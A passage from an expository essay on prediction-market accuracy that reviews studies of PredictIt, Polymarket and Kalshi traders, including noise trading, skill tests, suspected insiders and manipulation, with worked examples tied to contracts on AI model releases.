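The prices that traders chose for their orders also changed little. Groeger compared the distribution of these prices at 40, 20 and 10 days before the end, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between cumulative distributions. He found no significant difference between the three dates. This does not prove the distributions were the same, since the test can miss a real difference, especially when traders' decisions are not independent of each other. The comparison also leaves out the last ten days, when more than half of all shares changed hands, so it cannot show whether beliefs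 converged at the end.

### Were the losers really noise traders?

Groeger identifies noise traders mainly by their losses. "Day traders", the study's term for people who left the market with no shares, lost $27 on average. About 5% of traders lost more than $400, while fewer than 1% made more than $400. Groeger also wrote a simple program that copied the day traders' purchases and then sold as soon as someone offered a profitable price. The program avoided losses, which Groeger takes as a sign that many day traders were not behaving rationally.

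That comparison is unfair to the traders. The program searches the record for a later order that would yield a profit, but a person holding a falling share doesn't know whether such an order will arrive. Selling at a loss may be sensible after bad news about a candidate.

Some traders also have to lose money, because before fees one trader's gain is another's loss. Groeger lists an average trading loss of $215 for the Iowa market, but that can't be the average participant's overall result. Schmitz and Rothschild put the average loss at $5.19, all of it from fees.

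They also found that many of the losses occurred because people did not understand how the exchange worked. Only one candidate could win, so the prices of all the Yes shares should have added up to about $1. In the Republican market, the total once exceeded $2. It fell to between $1.10 and $1.20 after 1 December 2015, when PredictIt stopped making traders set aside money for combinations of losses that could not happen together.

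A simplified market shows how much this could cost. Suppose there are three candidates, with Yes shares priced at $0.50 for A, $0.40 for B and $0.25 for C, a total of $1.15. Someone who favours A can buy a Yes share and gain 50 cents if A wins or lose 50 cents otherwise. Alternatively, they can buy about 0.77 No shares on each of B and C, at $0.60 and $0.75 a share. If A wins, both No positions pay and the gain is again 50 cents. If B or C wins, one position pays and the other doesn't, and the total loss is only 27 cents. (PredictIt did not sell fractions of a share, but the same proportions work for larger bets.)

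After the December change, between 83% and 90% of purchases of Yes shares in the Republican market cost more than an equivalent set of No shares, even allowing for fees and spreads. Most traders never bought a No share. Traders who usually chose the cheaper route earned returns about 15 percentage points higher, controlling for stake size and trading activity.

A person could therefore have known a lot about Iowa and still lost money. Groeger's day traders may include such people as well as people who knew nothing. This matters because the argument requires orders that carry no information, and a well-informed person who overpays for a Yes share on Cruz still pushes Cruz's price up.

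### Working back from orders to beliefs

The economist Charles Manski pointed out in 2006 that a market price need not equal traders' average belief. Groeger therefore tried to estimate traders' beliefs from their orders, including those nobody accepted. If the market had failed to pool traders' information, a researcher with all the data might be able to.

Suppose a trader thinks the event has probability *q* and posts a limit order to buy Yes at price *p*. If the order fills, the trader's expected profit is *q* − *p*, so *q* must be at least *p* if the trader wants to make money.

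The decision to wait gives an upper limit on *q*. The trader could have bought at once at the best ask, *m*, for an expected profit of *q* − *m*. They chose a limit order instead, which has some chance *f* of finding a seller and is worth *f*(*q* − *p*). If they chose sensibly, then

*f*(*q* − *p*) ≥ *q* − *m*.

Collecting the terms in *q* gives *q*(1 − *f*) ≤ *m* − *fp*, and so

*q* ≤ (*m* − *fp*) / (1 − *f*).

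If a trader bids $0.50 when the best ask is $0.60, and the bid has a 50% chance of finding a seller, the trader must believe the event's probability is between 0.50 and 0.70. The upper bound is (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.50 = 0.70. At that probability, buying now would earn 10 cents on average, the same as a 50% chance of earning 20 cents from the bid. A trader who thought the event more likely than that would buy now rather than risk missing the trade. PredictIt's 10% fee on profits, which the formula leaves out, would raise the upper bound to about 0.72.

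But if the bid has a 90% chance of finding a seller, the upper bound is (0.60 − 0.45) / 0.10 = 1.5. No probability can exceed 1, so this bound is uninformative. Even a trader who was certain of the outcome would wait, because a 90% chance of making 50 cents is worth more than a sure 40 cents. The method therefore reveals least about traders whose limit orders are almost sure to find a seller. At these prices, the upper bound is useless once that chance reaches 80%.

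Groeger estimated those chances from how often similar orders had been matched, then calculated bounds on the average belief about each candidate. Each bound is an estimate with its own 95% confidence interval.

| Candidate | 95% interval for the lower bound on mean belief | 95% interval for the upper bound on mean belief | Average transaction price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz | 0.41 to 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.65 | 0.52 |
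| Trump | 0.26 to 0.46 | 0.38 to 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Rubio | 0.06 to 0.13 | 0.10 to 0.19 | 0.12 |

The average belief could thus be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.65 for Cruz and from 0.26 to 0.56 for Trump. Groeger concludes that the market provided no more information than was already public. According to the abstract, the estimates "cannot exclude aggregate beliefs equal to 0.5". That is true for Cruz and Trump, but Rubio's range, from 0.06 to 0.19, is well below 0.5, as Groeger acknowledges in the body of the paper.

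A probability of 0.5 is also not a sensible measure of ignorance in a race with 14 candidates, because somebody who knew nothing about them would give each a chance of about 0.07. The estimates clearly separate Rubio from the two leaders, though they can't show which leader traders thought more likely to win. In a close contest between two people, a well-informed trader might reasonably put either one's chance near 0.5.

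The ranges are also wide because a researcher can infer little from an order. A trader might be quite sure that Cruz's chance was 0.58, but a limit order at 0.50 could still be compatible with any belief from 0.50 to 0.70. Wide ranges are therefore weak evidence that traders were uncertain or disagreed.

To calculate the upper bounds, Groeger assumes that traders never update their beliefs in response to the order book, and defends this by pointing to the earlier tests, in which people seldom changed sides. The bounds therefore can't count as further evidence that traders fail to learn from the market, because the calculation assumes that they do. The estimates also exclude the last ten days of trading, when traders had the most news to respond to.

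### Whether noise traders are to blame

Groeger's data are reasonable evidence that many PredictIt traders stuck to their original positions, but much weaker evidence that noise traders were the reason. Showing that would require comparing markets that differed only in the amount of noise trading, and Groeger had only one large market and one small one.

Groeger also doubts that removing noise traders would be enough. Informed people would still have Carol's reason to hold back, and Groeger expects most of the activity to come shortly before the outcome. Groeger therefore considers other designs, such as betting mechanisms, as a possible remedy. But if trading would bunch at the end even without noise traders, the late surge in Iowa can't be evidence that they kept beliefs apart.

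PredictIt's $850 limit may explain more. Someone certain that Cruz would win could have bought at most 3,400 of his Yes shares at $0.25, in a market where traders exchanged nearly 1.6 million shares on the last day. Crane and Strumpf argue that this limit prevents people who trade for profit from setting the price. In the final month of the 2024 presidential race, PredictIt had an average Brier score of 0.219 (lower is better). Four markets without such a limit, including Polymarket and Kalshi, scored between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt still did better than the three poll-based models, which scored between 0.241 and 0.252. All these scores depend on a single result, though, and mostly reflect how high a chance each market or model gave Trump.

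Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?*, which examined more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the same campaign, points the other way. According to its abstract, as quoted in Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*, 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's. The exchanges did not all list the same contests, so PredictIt's may have been easier to predict. Crane and Strumpf's comparison is fairer because it covers the same race on the same days, but it leaves out the many smaller contracts that Clinton and Huang studied. Clinton and Huang also found that identical contracts traded at different prices on different exchanges, which is hard to explain if traders everywhere were learning from all the available prices.

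Nobody appears to have repeated Groeger's tests of consensus on a market without tight limits. Dubach had far more data, about 30 billion order-book events from Polymarket over 52 days in 2026, but used them to study trading conditions such as spreads and depth. Polymarket's public feed doesn't reliably show whether a buyer or a seller started a trade, but its blockchain records each account's trades, so a researcher could at least check whether traders there change sides more often than those on PredictIt did.

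The Iowa caucus is also an imperfect guide to contracts on AI releases, because nobody could have known the result in advance. Campaign workers and pollsters may each have known something useful, but the outcome depended on what voters did that evening. Traders who still disagreed the day before were not necessarily overlooking a secret that someone else in the market knew. An engineer who knows next week's launch date has much better information than anyone had about Iowa, and can use Polymarket to bet far more than $850 on it.

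Groeger's smaller market is closer to that situation. In 2015, 1,211 people traded on whether the US Supreme Court would rule in favour of marriage equality. The justices vote in private after hearing a case, so they and their clerks probably knew the likely ruling weeks before the public did. The contract's price averaged about $0.75, and the court did rule in favour. As in Iowa, most traders stayed on the side they had started on, and volume jumped as the decision approached. Groeger sees the late jump as a bad sign for anyone who wants information early. But the price could have averaged $0.75 either by staying flat throughout or by climbing after the justices had voted, and only a climb would have given outsiders any warning.

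## The case that a few informed traders suffice

Most of Groeger's traders stuck with the side they started on, but that matters less if a few well-informed people set the price. Some traders influence the price more than others, because it depends on how much money each will stake and on who is still willing to buy or sell once the rest have finished.

### What a price reveals about beliefs

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2005) worked out how much an outsider can infer about traders' beliefs from a price. In the simplest version of his model, traders have equal budgets, care only about expected profit and are each too small to move the price. Traders who think the event's probability is above the price *p* spend their whole budget on Yes shares, and those who think it is lower spend theirs on No shares.

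Suppose there are *N* traders with $1 each, and a share *s* of them buy Yes. They get *sN*/*p* Yes shares, while the others get (1 − *s*)*N*/(1 − *p*) No shares. Every Yes share has a matching No share, so the two numbers must be equal:

*s*/*p* = (1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*), and therefore *s* = *p*.

At a price of 0.25, exactly a quarter of traders put the probability above 0.25. The price doesn't depend on how far above or below it their beliefs are. The average belief is lowest if three-quarters of traders are certain that the event won't happen and the rest put its probability barely above 0.25, which gives about 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.06. It is highest if three-quarters of traders are just below 0.25 and the rest are certain that the event will happen, which gives about 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.44. At a price of *p*, the average belief can lie anywhere between *p*² and 2*p* − *p*². This range is widest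 at a price of 0.50, where it runs from 0.25 to 0.75.

Manski also showed that traders can learn from the price without changing it. Suppose a trader who put the chance of a launch at 0.65 sees a price of 0.25 and lowers their estimate to 0.45. They still think Yes shares are cheap, so they keep spending everything on them. Beliefs can move much closer together this way, and as long as nobody's belief crosses the price, everybody stays on the same side. PredictIt's traders, who rarely switched sides, may have learned from prices like this.

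### If traders hold some money back

Few people would stake everything they have on a contract that looks slightly cheap. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied to Manski with a model of more cautious traders. They have logarithmic utility, which means that doubling their wealth is always worth the same to them and losing all of it is intolerable. A trader with wealth *y* and belief *b* who buys *x* Yes shares has an expected utility of

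*b* ln(*y* + *x*(1 − *p*)) + (1 − *b*) ln(*y* − *xp*).

Setting the derivative with respect to *x* to zero gives the best number of shares to buy:

*x* = *y*(*b* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)).

A negative *x* means the trader buys No shares. The market balances when these orders add up to zero, which happens when the sum of *y*(*b* − *p*) over all traders is zero. The price is then the average belief, weighted by wealth.

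For example, at a price of 0.25, a trader with $100 who believes the probability is 0.40 buys 80 Yes shares for $20. A sceptic with $100 who believes it is 0.10 buys 80 No shares for $60. Their orders match, and 0.25 is the average of their beliefs. In Manski's model, the first trader would spend the full $100 on 400 Yes shares, and three such sceptics would be needed to buy the matching No shares.

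Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's model a worst case. They simulated markets in which traders had several other attitudes to risk. When traders' beliefs spanned ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average belief. The gap grew as beliefs spread out and was usually largest for prices near 0 or 1.

They also compared real-money prices with 1.4 million forecasts from a free contest on American football games, and found that prices were close to the average or median forecast. The contest's players didn't set those prices, so the comparison works only if both groups held similar beliefs. Beliefs were much more dispersed in a consumer survey they used, where people's estimates of the chance that a stock fund would gain at least 10% in a year averaged 31%, with a standard deviation of 25 points. With beliefs that far apart, the price depended heavily on traders'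 attitudes to risk.

Neither model fits Polymarket or Kalshi exactly. Someone who deposits $20 for fun may well stake all of it, as Manski assumes, while a professional firm has to limit its losses. Equal budgets are clearly unrealistic. On Kalshi's 2024 election markets, Crane and Strumpf found that people who made more than 5,000 trades accounted for 79% of the money traded. In the main contract, those frequent traders put 64% of their money on Trump, while people who traded only once put 73% on Kamala Harris. Manski's formula still works in such a market if *s* is the share of dollars rather than the share of people. In both models, the price therefore mostly reflects the beliefs of the traders who bring the most money.

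Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that a contract's price may not approximate the wealth-weighted average of traders' beliefs when traders fall into two distant camps. Such a split is more likely over AGI than over next week's model release, so the price is more likely to be close to that average for a contract on the release.

### How much money the informed need

Even an accurate average of beliefs can miss what traders know together, as with Alice and Bob's two facts about the launch. The case for a small informed group is therefore strongest when one person knows a lot, like an engineer who has seen the launch date.

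The formula from Wolfers and Zitzewitz gives the share of wealth an informed trader needs to move the price. Suppose she is certain that a launch will happen, and the other traders' average belief is 0.25. If she holds a share *w* of all the traders' wealth, the price is *w* + 0.25(1 − *w*). With 3% of the wealth, she raises the price only to 0.27, and she needs 60% to raise it to 0.70.

A few traders can thus set the price if they have most of the money or if other traders stop betting against them. Some may stop because they lose interest, but others may see the price rise and infer that somebody knows something. In that case the market still relies on people learning from prices, a step Groeger doubts.

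The idea that a minority of traders sets the price goes back to *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market*, a 1992 study by Forsythe, Nelson, Neumann and Wright. They wanted to explain how the Iowa Electronic Markets had produced accurate election prices in 1988, when only members of the University of Iowa could trade. Their answer, now called the marginal-trader hypothesis, was that the average participant makes familiar errors of judgement, but a small group of active, unbiased traders sets the price. Crane and Strumpf also cite a 2004 study by Oliven and Rietz for this account.

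Suppose fans of an AI company are bidding up to $0.60 for Yes shares in a launch that an analyst thinks has a 40% chance of happening. She sells to the fans bidding $0.60, then to those bidding $0.55 and $0.50, and stops when the best remaining bid is $0.40. None of the fans has changed their mind, but the price now matches her estimate. She is the marginal trader, because she decides where trading stops. If she runs out of money before the fans do, the price stays too high.

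The Iowa markets were too small to show whether a few informed traders can set the price on a large public exchange. Crane and Strumpf tested this on Kalshi by comparing people's trades with how their home areas voted. People who traded only occasionally leaned towards their area's preferred party, but those with more than 100 trades, who accounted for 93% of the money, did not. The areas that supplied most of the trading leaned heavily Democratic, yet the price implied a higher chance of a Trump win than the leading poll-based models did.

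This is good evidence that a price need not follow the typical trader's political preferences, but weaker evidence that the frequent traders knew more about the election. Although they had the highest returns, they had bet mostly on Trump, who won, and one election isn't enough to tell whether they knew more or were lucky.

### The skilled 3% on Polymarket

Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung (2026) examined every Polymarket trade from 2023 to 2025 in *Prediction Market Accuracy*, covering 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion in trading. They tried to separate skilled accounts from lucky ones with a test that Nechepurenko (2026) describes in detail in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*.

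The researchers first calculate how much each account made or lost. They then keep the market, size, price and time of every trade, but randomly choose whether the account was buying or selling. They make one choice for all of an account's trades on the same event, because a person who buys Yes on Trump and No on Harris is making a single bet. They repeat this 10,000 times and count an account as skilled if fewer than 5% of the simulated profits equal or exceed its real profit.

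| Group | What puts an account in it | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled winners | Profit too high to attribute to chance | 3.14% |
| Lucky winners | Profit that chance could explain | 29.0% |
| Unlucky losers | Loss that chance could explain | 61.4% |
| Unskilled losers | Loss too large to attribute to chance | 6.4% |
| Market makers | Trading pattern typical of firms that supply standing offers | 0.1% |

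Skilled winners and market makers together took more than 30% of the gains, and lucky winners took the rest. A large profit was a poor guide to skill. The Jerusalem Post reports that only 12% of the biggest winners beat their simulations, and that about 60% of lucky winners lost money on a separate set of events. When skilled accounts were buying on balance, the price tended to rise next and the event was more likely to happen. Prices were also closer to the eventual outcome when these accounts did more of the trading. The other traders supplied most of the volume but did not make prices more accurate, as Gómez-Cram explains in *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*

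The 3.14% figure means little by itself, because up to 5% of accounts would pass the test even if everybody chose sides by tossing a coin. The better evidence is that skill persisted. When the researchers randomly divided events into two sets, 44% of the accounts that looked skilled in the first also looked skilled in the second. Chance alone would give at most about 5%, and published studies of mutual-fund managers find about 10%.

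Some of that persistence could come from a trading style that requires no knowledge. A trader who only buys Yes shares at $0.90, in contracts that really have a 90% chance of paying, makes nothing in the long run because one loss cancels nine wins. But they have a 35% chance of winning ten events in a row, a record that only one in 1,024 random combinations of buying and selling would match. A trader with that record would pass the test easily and have the same 35% chance of passing it again on ten other events. This trading style would less easily explain why skilled accounts' orders also predict the next change in price.

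Dividing the events at random also means that the two sets cover the same period. The 44% therefore shows that accounts did consistently well across events, but not that a skilled account will still be skilled next year.

### The 1,950 suspected insiders

The test cannot detect an insider who trades only once. The simulation reverses each bet half the time, so its profit on a single winning bet matches the real profit in about 50% of cases, far above the 5% threshold. Even a trader who always wins must bet on at least five events to get below that threshold, since the chance of calling five coin tosses correctly is about 3%.

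Polymarket's best-known insider case shows how serious this gap is. In April 2026, US prosecutors charged Gannon Van Dyke, an army master sergeant, with using classified information to bet on the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. He allegedly made $409,881 from thirteen trades in the week before the operation. Gómez-Cram and colleagues examined three suspicious accounts that had bet on Maduro's removal, and their skill test classified all three as lucky, including the largest, whose profit matches the figure in the indictment to the dollar.

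They therefore used a different method to look for one-time insiders. They flagged accounts opened within seven days before an event that traded only on that event and stopped once it resolved. Each account also needed at least $1,000 in trading volume and $1,000 in profit. This produced 1,950 suspected insiders, with a median profit of $2,758 and an average of about $15,000. According to crypto.news, these accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times as much per dollar as skilled traders did, but they traded on too few events to explain Polymarket's overall accuracy.

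Nechepurenko points out that many innocent traders fit the same description. A newcomer might join during a widely reported crisis, win one bet and never return. Some experienced traders open a new account for each event to protect their privacy. The 1,950 accounts are therefore only possible cases of insider trading, and nobody has measured how many of their owners had inside information.

The profit requirement is a more basic problem. Gómez-Cram and colleagues found that the suspected insiders' orders strongly predicted how events turned out, but an account that bet on the wrong side would rarely have made the $1,000 needed to be on the list. The requirement may also exaggerate these accounts' effect on prices, because a purchase is more likely to be profitable if the price rises afterwards. A fairer test would drop the profit requirement, flag every new account that bet heavily on one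 event, and check whether those accounts won more often than the prices they paid implied.

Even with this selection in their favour, heavier trading by suspected insiders did not significantly reduce the gap between price and outcome. Their trades pushed prices in the right direction, but apparently not far enough, or not for long enough, to make a measurable difference.

### Profits that come from patience

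Traders can also make money without knowing more than others. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues studied 588 million Polymarket trades worth $67 billion and found that the top 1% of profitable users made 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders mostly posted limit orders and waited, while unsuccessful ones mostly used market orders. Using only limit orders, rather than only market orders, was associated with a probability of losing money nearly 36 percentage points lower, according to InGame.

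Successful traders' limit orders also tended to be on the side that eventually won, so patience was not their only advantage. But Akey and colleagues found only modest persistence in traders' monthly results, and they caution that even this may reflect which accounts kept trading. After closely examining the most successful accounts, they concluded that insider trading probably doesn't explain the largest winners' profits.

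A study by Joshua Della Vedova, summarized in Quantpedia's *Who Profits from Prediction Markets?*, found that ordinary traders picked the winning side 51.3% of the time but lost money, while automated traders did no better than a coin toss and earned $133 million. More accurate traders were not more profitable, usually because they bought after the price already reflected the information. Someone who pays $0.97 for a Yes share the day after a company confirms its launch date will almost certainly be right, but will earn very little and tell other traders nothing new.

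A trader can pass the skill test without having any opinion about the event. One who regularly buys at 0.34 and sells at 0.40 makes a steady profit, and reversing those trades turns each profit into a loss, so the account will look skilled. Gómez-Cram and colleagues put market makers in a separate group, but smaller traders who earn money in the same way may remain among the 3%. The finding that skilled accounts' orders predict outcomes suggests that many of them know something, but it doesn't show how much of their profit comes from that knowledge.

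### Private information or quick reactions

An outsider hoping to learn a secret early also needs to know whether these accounts trade before the news or just react to it quickly. Suppose one trader has a program that buys Yes shares within a second of each company announcement, while another works at the company and buys two weeks beforehand. If both always choose the winning side, they can get the same result in the skill test, because it keeps the timing of every trade fixed, even though the first trader gives outsiders no lead time.

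Nechepurenko makes the same objection, noting that the skilled group could include people who follow basketball injuries closely, build weather models or trade on classified information. Gómez-Cram's own summary describes skilled accounts as reacting to news as soon as it arrives, which suggests that speed explains at least some of their success. To separate speed from private information, a researcher would have to find the first public report of each event and check which accounts had bought before it. It would also help to distinguish knowing whether an event will happen from knowing when. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) finds that earlier studies of Polymarket traders did not make this distinction.

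Company earnings offer a closer parallel to AI releases, because some employees know the figures before the public does. Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Financial Prediction Markets*, studied Polymarket contracts that pay if a company's earnings exceed the analysts' consensus forecast. One day before the announcement, the markets correctly predicted 78% of outcomes, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts. Some of that advantage might come from trades by employees or their friends. But analysts update their forecasts infrequently, so a trader who read the latest public news could also beat them.

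### Whether AI markets attract such traders

The results for Polymarket as a whole are weak evidence about AI contracts. Sports, politics and cryptocurrency made up about 90% of the trading in the data that Gómez-Cram and colleagues used. Technology, culture, economics and finance together made up the rest. Nechepurenko argues that the researchers should report skill separately for each category, because knowing about basketball injuries doesn't help a trader predict when Google will release a model.

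A small market also gives specialists little reason to do research. Kalshi opened contracts on 24 races for the House of Representatives six days before the 2024 election, and they attracted less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each. Their average Brier score was 0.241, barely better than the 0.25 from giving every candidate a 50% chance. FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model scored 0.192. Kalshi had beaten the same model in the presidential race, where there was far more money to win.

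*Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) finds that Polymarket contracts with wider spreads, which are typical of niche markets, had lower forecast errors, and attributes this to informed specialists. But the errors may be lower simply because many of these contracts are on unlikely events, which are easy to predict. Dubach found that spreads are widest relative to price on such events. A contract priced at 0.05 that doesn't pay has a squared error of only 0.0025, even if no informed specialist traded it.

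Some AI markets could still support a skilled minority of traders. Companies release models every few weeks and leaderboard contracts resolve on a regular schedule, so a specialist can practise, build up money and keep trading. Proofs of famous conjectures are much rarer, and experience trading on one may not help much with the next.

Insiders don't need such practice because they already have the information. The median profit among suspected insiders was $2,758, which suggests that a few thousand dollars may be enough to tempt them. Insiders also seem to favour contracts on whether something will happen by a given date, which is how AI release contracts are structured. According to *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), 87.5% of documented insider cases on Polymarket involved contracts of this kind.

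In a quiet market, one insider with a few hundred dollars can move the price a long way, but so can a fan. If the price of a launch contract jumps from 0.25 to 0.50, an outsider can look up the buyer's past trades on Polymarket's blockchain. Those trades help identify a specialist with a good record, but they are much less useful for spotting an employee who opened the account that morning.

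## Do noise traders help or harm the price?

Noise traders make a price harder to interpret, but the money they lose gives informed people a reason to trade. The three views differ on which effect matters more.

### Why somebody has to lose money

Suppose an analyst can work out when a model will launch by spending $500 worth of time on public hints. If the price already reflects everything that such research could uncover, she and every other analyst can read the price instead, so nobody does the research. But then the price contains none of it, and anyone who does spend the $500 can expect a large profit, so neither situation can last. This is the paradox in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980). Prices can't fully reflect information that costs something to obtain, because the people who obtained it would earn nothing from it.

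Grossman and Stiglitz avoid the paradox by adding noise, in the form of random changes in an asset's supply. Traders who haven't paid for the information can't tell whether a high price comes from informed buying or from a shortage. People keep paying for information until they would do just as well by reading the price for free. At that point, the squared correlation between the price and the information is

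*ρ*² = 1 − (exp(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*,

where *c* is the cost of the information, *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *n* is the variance that the information explains divided by the variance it leaves unexplained. With *n* = 1 and *ac* = 0.1, *ρ*² is 0.78. If the information costs twice as much, *ρ*² drops to 0.51.

The amount of noise doesn't appear in the formula. More noise hides informed trades better, which makes research more profitable, so more people do it. In this model, the extra research exactly cancels the effect of the extra noise.

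That result needs a supply of people who can become informed, which is plausible for analysts who study public hints. But an honest outsider can't buy an unannounced launch date, and more betting by fans doesn't increase the number of employees who know it. The paradox also matters less for those employees, because they learned the date at work without paying for it (though trading on it could get them fired). They still need somebody to trade with.

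### Kyle's insider

Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, asked how much of an insider's knowledge reaches the price. In his model, a single insider knows what an asset is worth. Competing market makers see only the total of her order and the noise traders' random orders, then set the price, as in Ostrovsky's later version.

Kyle assumes that values and noise orders follow normal distributions, so a contract that pays either $1 or nothing doesn't quite fit. This example instead uses a contract that pays $1 for each point a new model scores on a test. The public expects 50 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Noise traders are as likely to buy as to sell, and their net order has a standard deviation of 1,000 contracts.

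Market makers raise the price by an amount *λ* (lambda) for each contract that traders buy on balance. If the true score is *v* and the insider buys *x* contracts, her average profit is

(*v* − 50 − *λx*)*x*,

which is highest at *x* = (*v* − 50)/(2*λ*). She stops there because buying more would raise the price of her whole order. Market makers don't know *v*, but they know how she chooses *x*. They therefore pick the *λ* that makes the price equal to the average score among all the cases that could have produced the total order they see. Solving the two conditions together gives

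*λ* = *σ*ᵥ / (2*σ*ᵤ),

where *σ*ᵥ is the standard deviation of the value and *σ*ᵤ that of the noise orders. Here *λ* is 10/2,000, or half a cent per contract.

If the true score is 60, the insider buys 1,000 contracts. The price averages $55, halfway from $50 to the contract's true value of $60, and she makes $5,000 on average. But if noise traders happen to sell 1,000 contracts the same day, the two orders cancel, the price stays at $50, and her trade is completely hidden.

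If the standard deviation of noise trading doubles to 2,000 contracts, market makers halve *λ*, because a large order is more likely to come from noise traders. The insider responds by buying 2,000 contracts. The price still averages $55, so her profit doubles to $10,000.

In this model, noise traders neither improve nor damage the price. However many there are, the price removes half the variance in the contract's value, from 100 to 50, which cuts an outsider's uncertainty about the score from a standard deviation of 10 points to about 7. Noise traders lose money to the insider, and the more of them there are, the more she earns.

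Kyle notes that this would not hold if the insider disliked risk, since she would hesitate to double her bet. When trading continues over many rounds instead of one, she spreads out her orders, and all her information reaches the price by the close.

### When nobody has to set a fair price

Kyle's market makers see the total order before they set a price, and competition keeps that price fair. In a limit-order book, people must post offers before they know who will accept them. Noise traders can post offers too, so their guesses may set the price directly, as in Groeger's example of sellers who hold it below $0.25. Professional firms could correct this, but big institutions supply only about 5% of matched bids on Kalshi, according to the exchange, as quoted in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026). More than 2,000 smaller traders supply the rest.

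Standing offers can slow a price's response to new information when the people making them don't consider who might accept them. In *Liquidity and Prediction Market Efficiency*, Tetlock (2008) studied sports and financial contracts on the TradeSports exchange. He found that liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, did not bring prices closer to outcomes and sometimes left them further away.

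For example, suppose fans have left 10,000 Yes shares on offer at $0.30 when an engineer learns that a launch is certain. She must buy all of them before the best offer rises. If the fans had offered only 100 shares, an order for 100 shares would have been enough to raise it. In Tetlock's data, traders whose limit orders were accepted while information was arriving lost money on average. That fits his explanation, but careful traders could show the same pattern, because they too expect to lose money when news breaks and to make it back at quieter times.

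A laboratory experiment can separate the effect of noise trading from other differences between markets. In *How Noise Trading Affects Markets* (2009), Bloomfield, O'Hara and Saar studied laboratory markets where some participants traded despite having neither information nor any outside reason to trade. These participants increased volume but made prices slower to adjust to new information.

Researchers can also estimate *λ* in a real order book, as Tsang and Yang (2026) did in *The Anatomy of Polymarket* for the Yes contract on Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. For each 30-day window, they measured how far the price moved in an hour for every million dollars of net buying. At the highest estimate, $1 million would move a price of 0.50 by about 13 percentage points. By October 2024, the same amount would have moved it by only a quarter of a percentage point.

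The levels may be too high. The blockchain data didn't show who had started each trade, so Tsang and Yang counted a trade as a purchase if the price had just risen, which automatically links buying to price rises. Still, the method alone can't easily explain a fall this large.

A low *λ* means that trades move the price only a little, not that the price is accurate. In Kyle's formula, *λ* falls when noise increases and also when insiders know less, and the price removes half the variance in both cases.

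### The 2024 election markets

Clinton and Huang studied large prediction markets during the 2024 campaign, looking for signs that traders were reacting to each other rather than to news. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets showed negative serial correlation, meaning a rise one day tended to come before a fall the next. The article calls this a textbook sign of noise trading and overreaction.

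The 58% figure would be weak evidence unless it counts only statistically significant cases, because about half of all markets would show a negative correlation by chance if daily price changes were completely unpredictable. Prices can also appear to reverse when nobody has changed their mind. With a bid of 0.34 and an ask of 0.40, the last trade of the day might be a purchase at 0.40 on Monday, a sale at 0.34 on Tuesday and a purchase at 0.40 on Wednesday.

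Clinton and Huang's comparison of exchanges provides better evidence. Daily price changes for the same candidate were only weakly related across platforms, even though traders could all follow the same campaign. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of a Trump contract and a Kamala Harris contract did not add up to $1, according to Good Authority. If a Trump contract costs $0.60 on one exchange and a Harris contract costs $0.37 on another, someone can buy both for $0.97 and collect $1 if either candidate wins. These opportunities peaked in the last two weeks, when optimists would expect prices to agree most closely.

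Some of the gaps may have been too small to cover fees. Others may have lasted because few people could trade on both sides. Polymarket was closed to US investors at the time (Fortune, 2024), so Americans could not legally buy underpriced shares there. Tsang and Yang found the opposite trend within Polymarket, where the prices of Yes and No shares on the same candidate came closer to adding up to $1 as trading grew.

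Traders do correct such errors when they can. Saguillo, Ghafouri and Kiffer estimate that people made about $40 million on Polymarket by exploiting prices that were inconsistent with each other. These trades make prices consistent but not necessarily accurate. If Yes costs $0.70 and No costs $0.30, nobody can make a risk-free profit, even if the true chance of Yes is 0.20.

Polymarket's price changes weren't all noise either. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) estimated how much each of nine betting platforms contributed to lasting price changes during the same campaign. Polymarket and Betfair, a British betting exchange, together accounted for nearly 85%. A platform that others follow isn't necessarily correct, but this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Polymarket's traders were mostly reacting to each other.

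Clinton and Huang's accuracy figures also need a correction. In a revised abstract, they specify that PredictIt's 93% is for the eve of the election, while Kalshi's 78% and Polymarket's 67% are averages over all active markets. Prices are usually more accurate just before an event, so the comparison favors PredictIt.

### Manipulators and fake trades

Some traders may also want to move the price itself, such as a company that wants its next model to look imminent. In Kyle's model, a manipulator whose aim nobody knows acts as noise, which makes informed trading more profitable and leads the insider to bet more against them. Robin Hanson and Ryan Oprea argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that the extra profit can attract enough new research to make the price more accurate than it would have been without the manipulator. Tsang and Yang cite a 2006 laboratory experiment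 by Hanson and colleagues in which manipulators often failed to make prices less accurate, because other traders bet against them.

The best-known case of suspected manipulation on Polymarket turned out to be an ordinary bet. In October 2024, a few large accounts put about $30 million on Trump, and commentators wondered whether somebody was trying to make him look like the favourite. Money then flowed into Harris contracts too, which suggests that other traders were willing to bet against him. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) points out that the biggest Trump bettor had moved the price towards the eventual result and made almost $50 million.

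That doesn't show that the market could have resisted a real manipulator. Even with Tsang and Yang's low October estimate of *λ*, $30 million of net buying would raise a price of 0.50 to about 0.57. Most AI contracts attract far less money than presidential election contracts, so a much smaller sum could move their prices.

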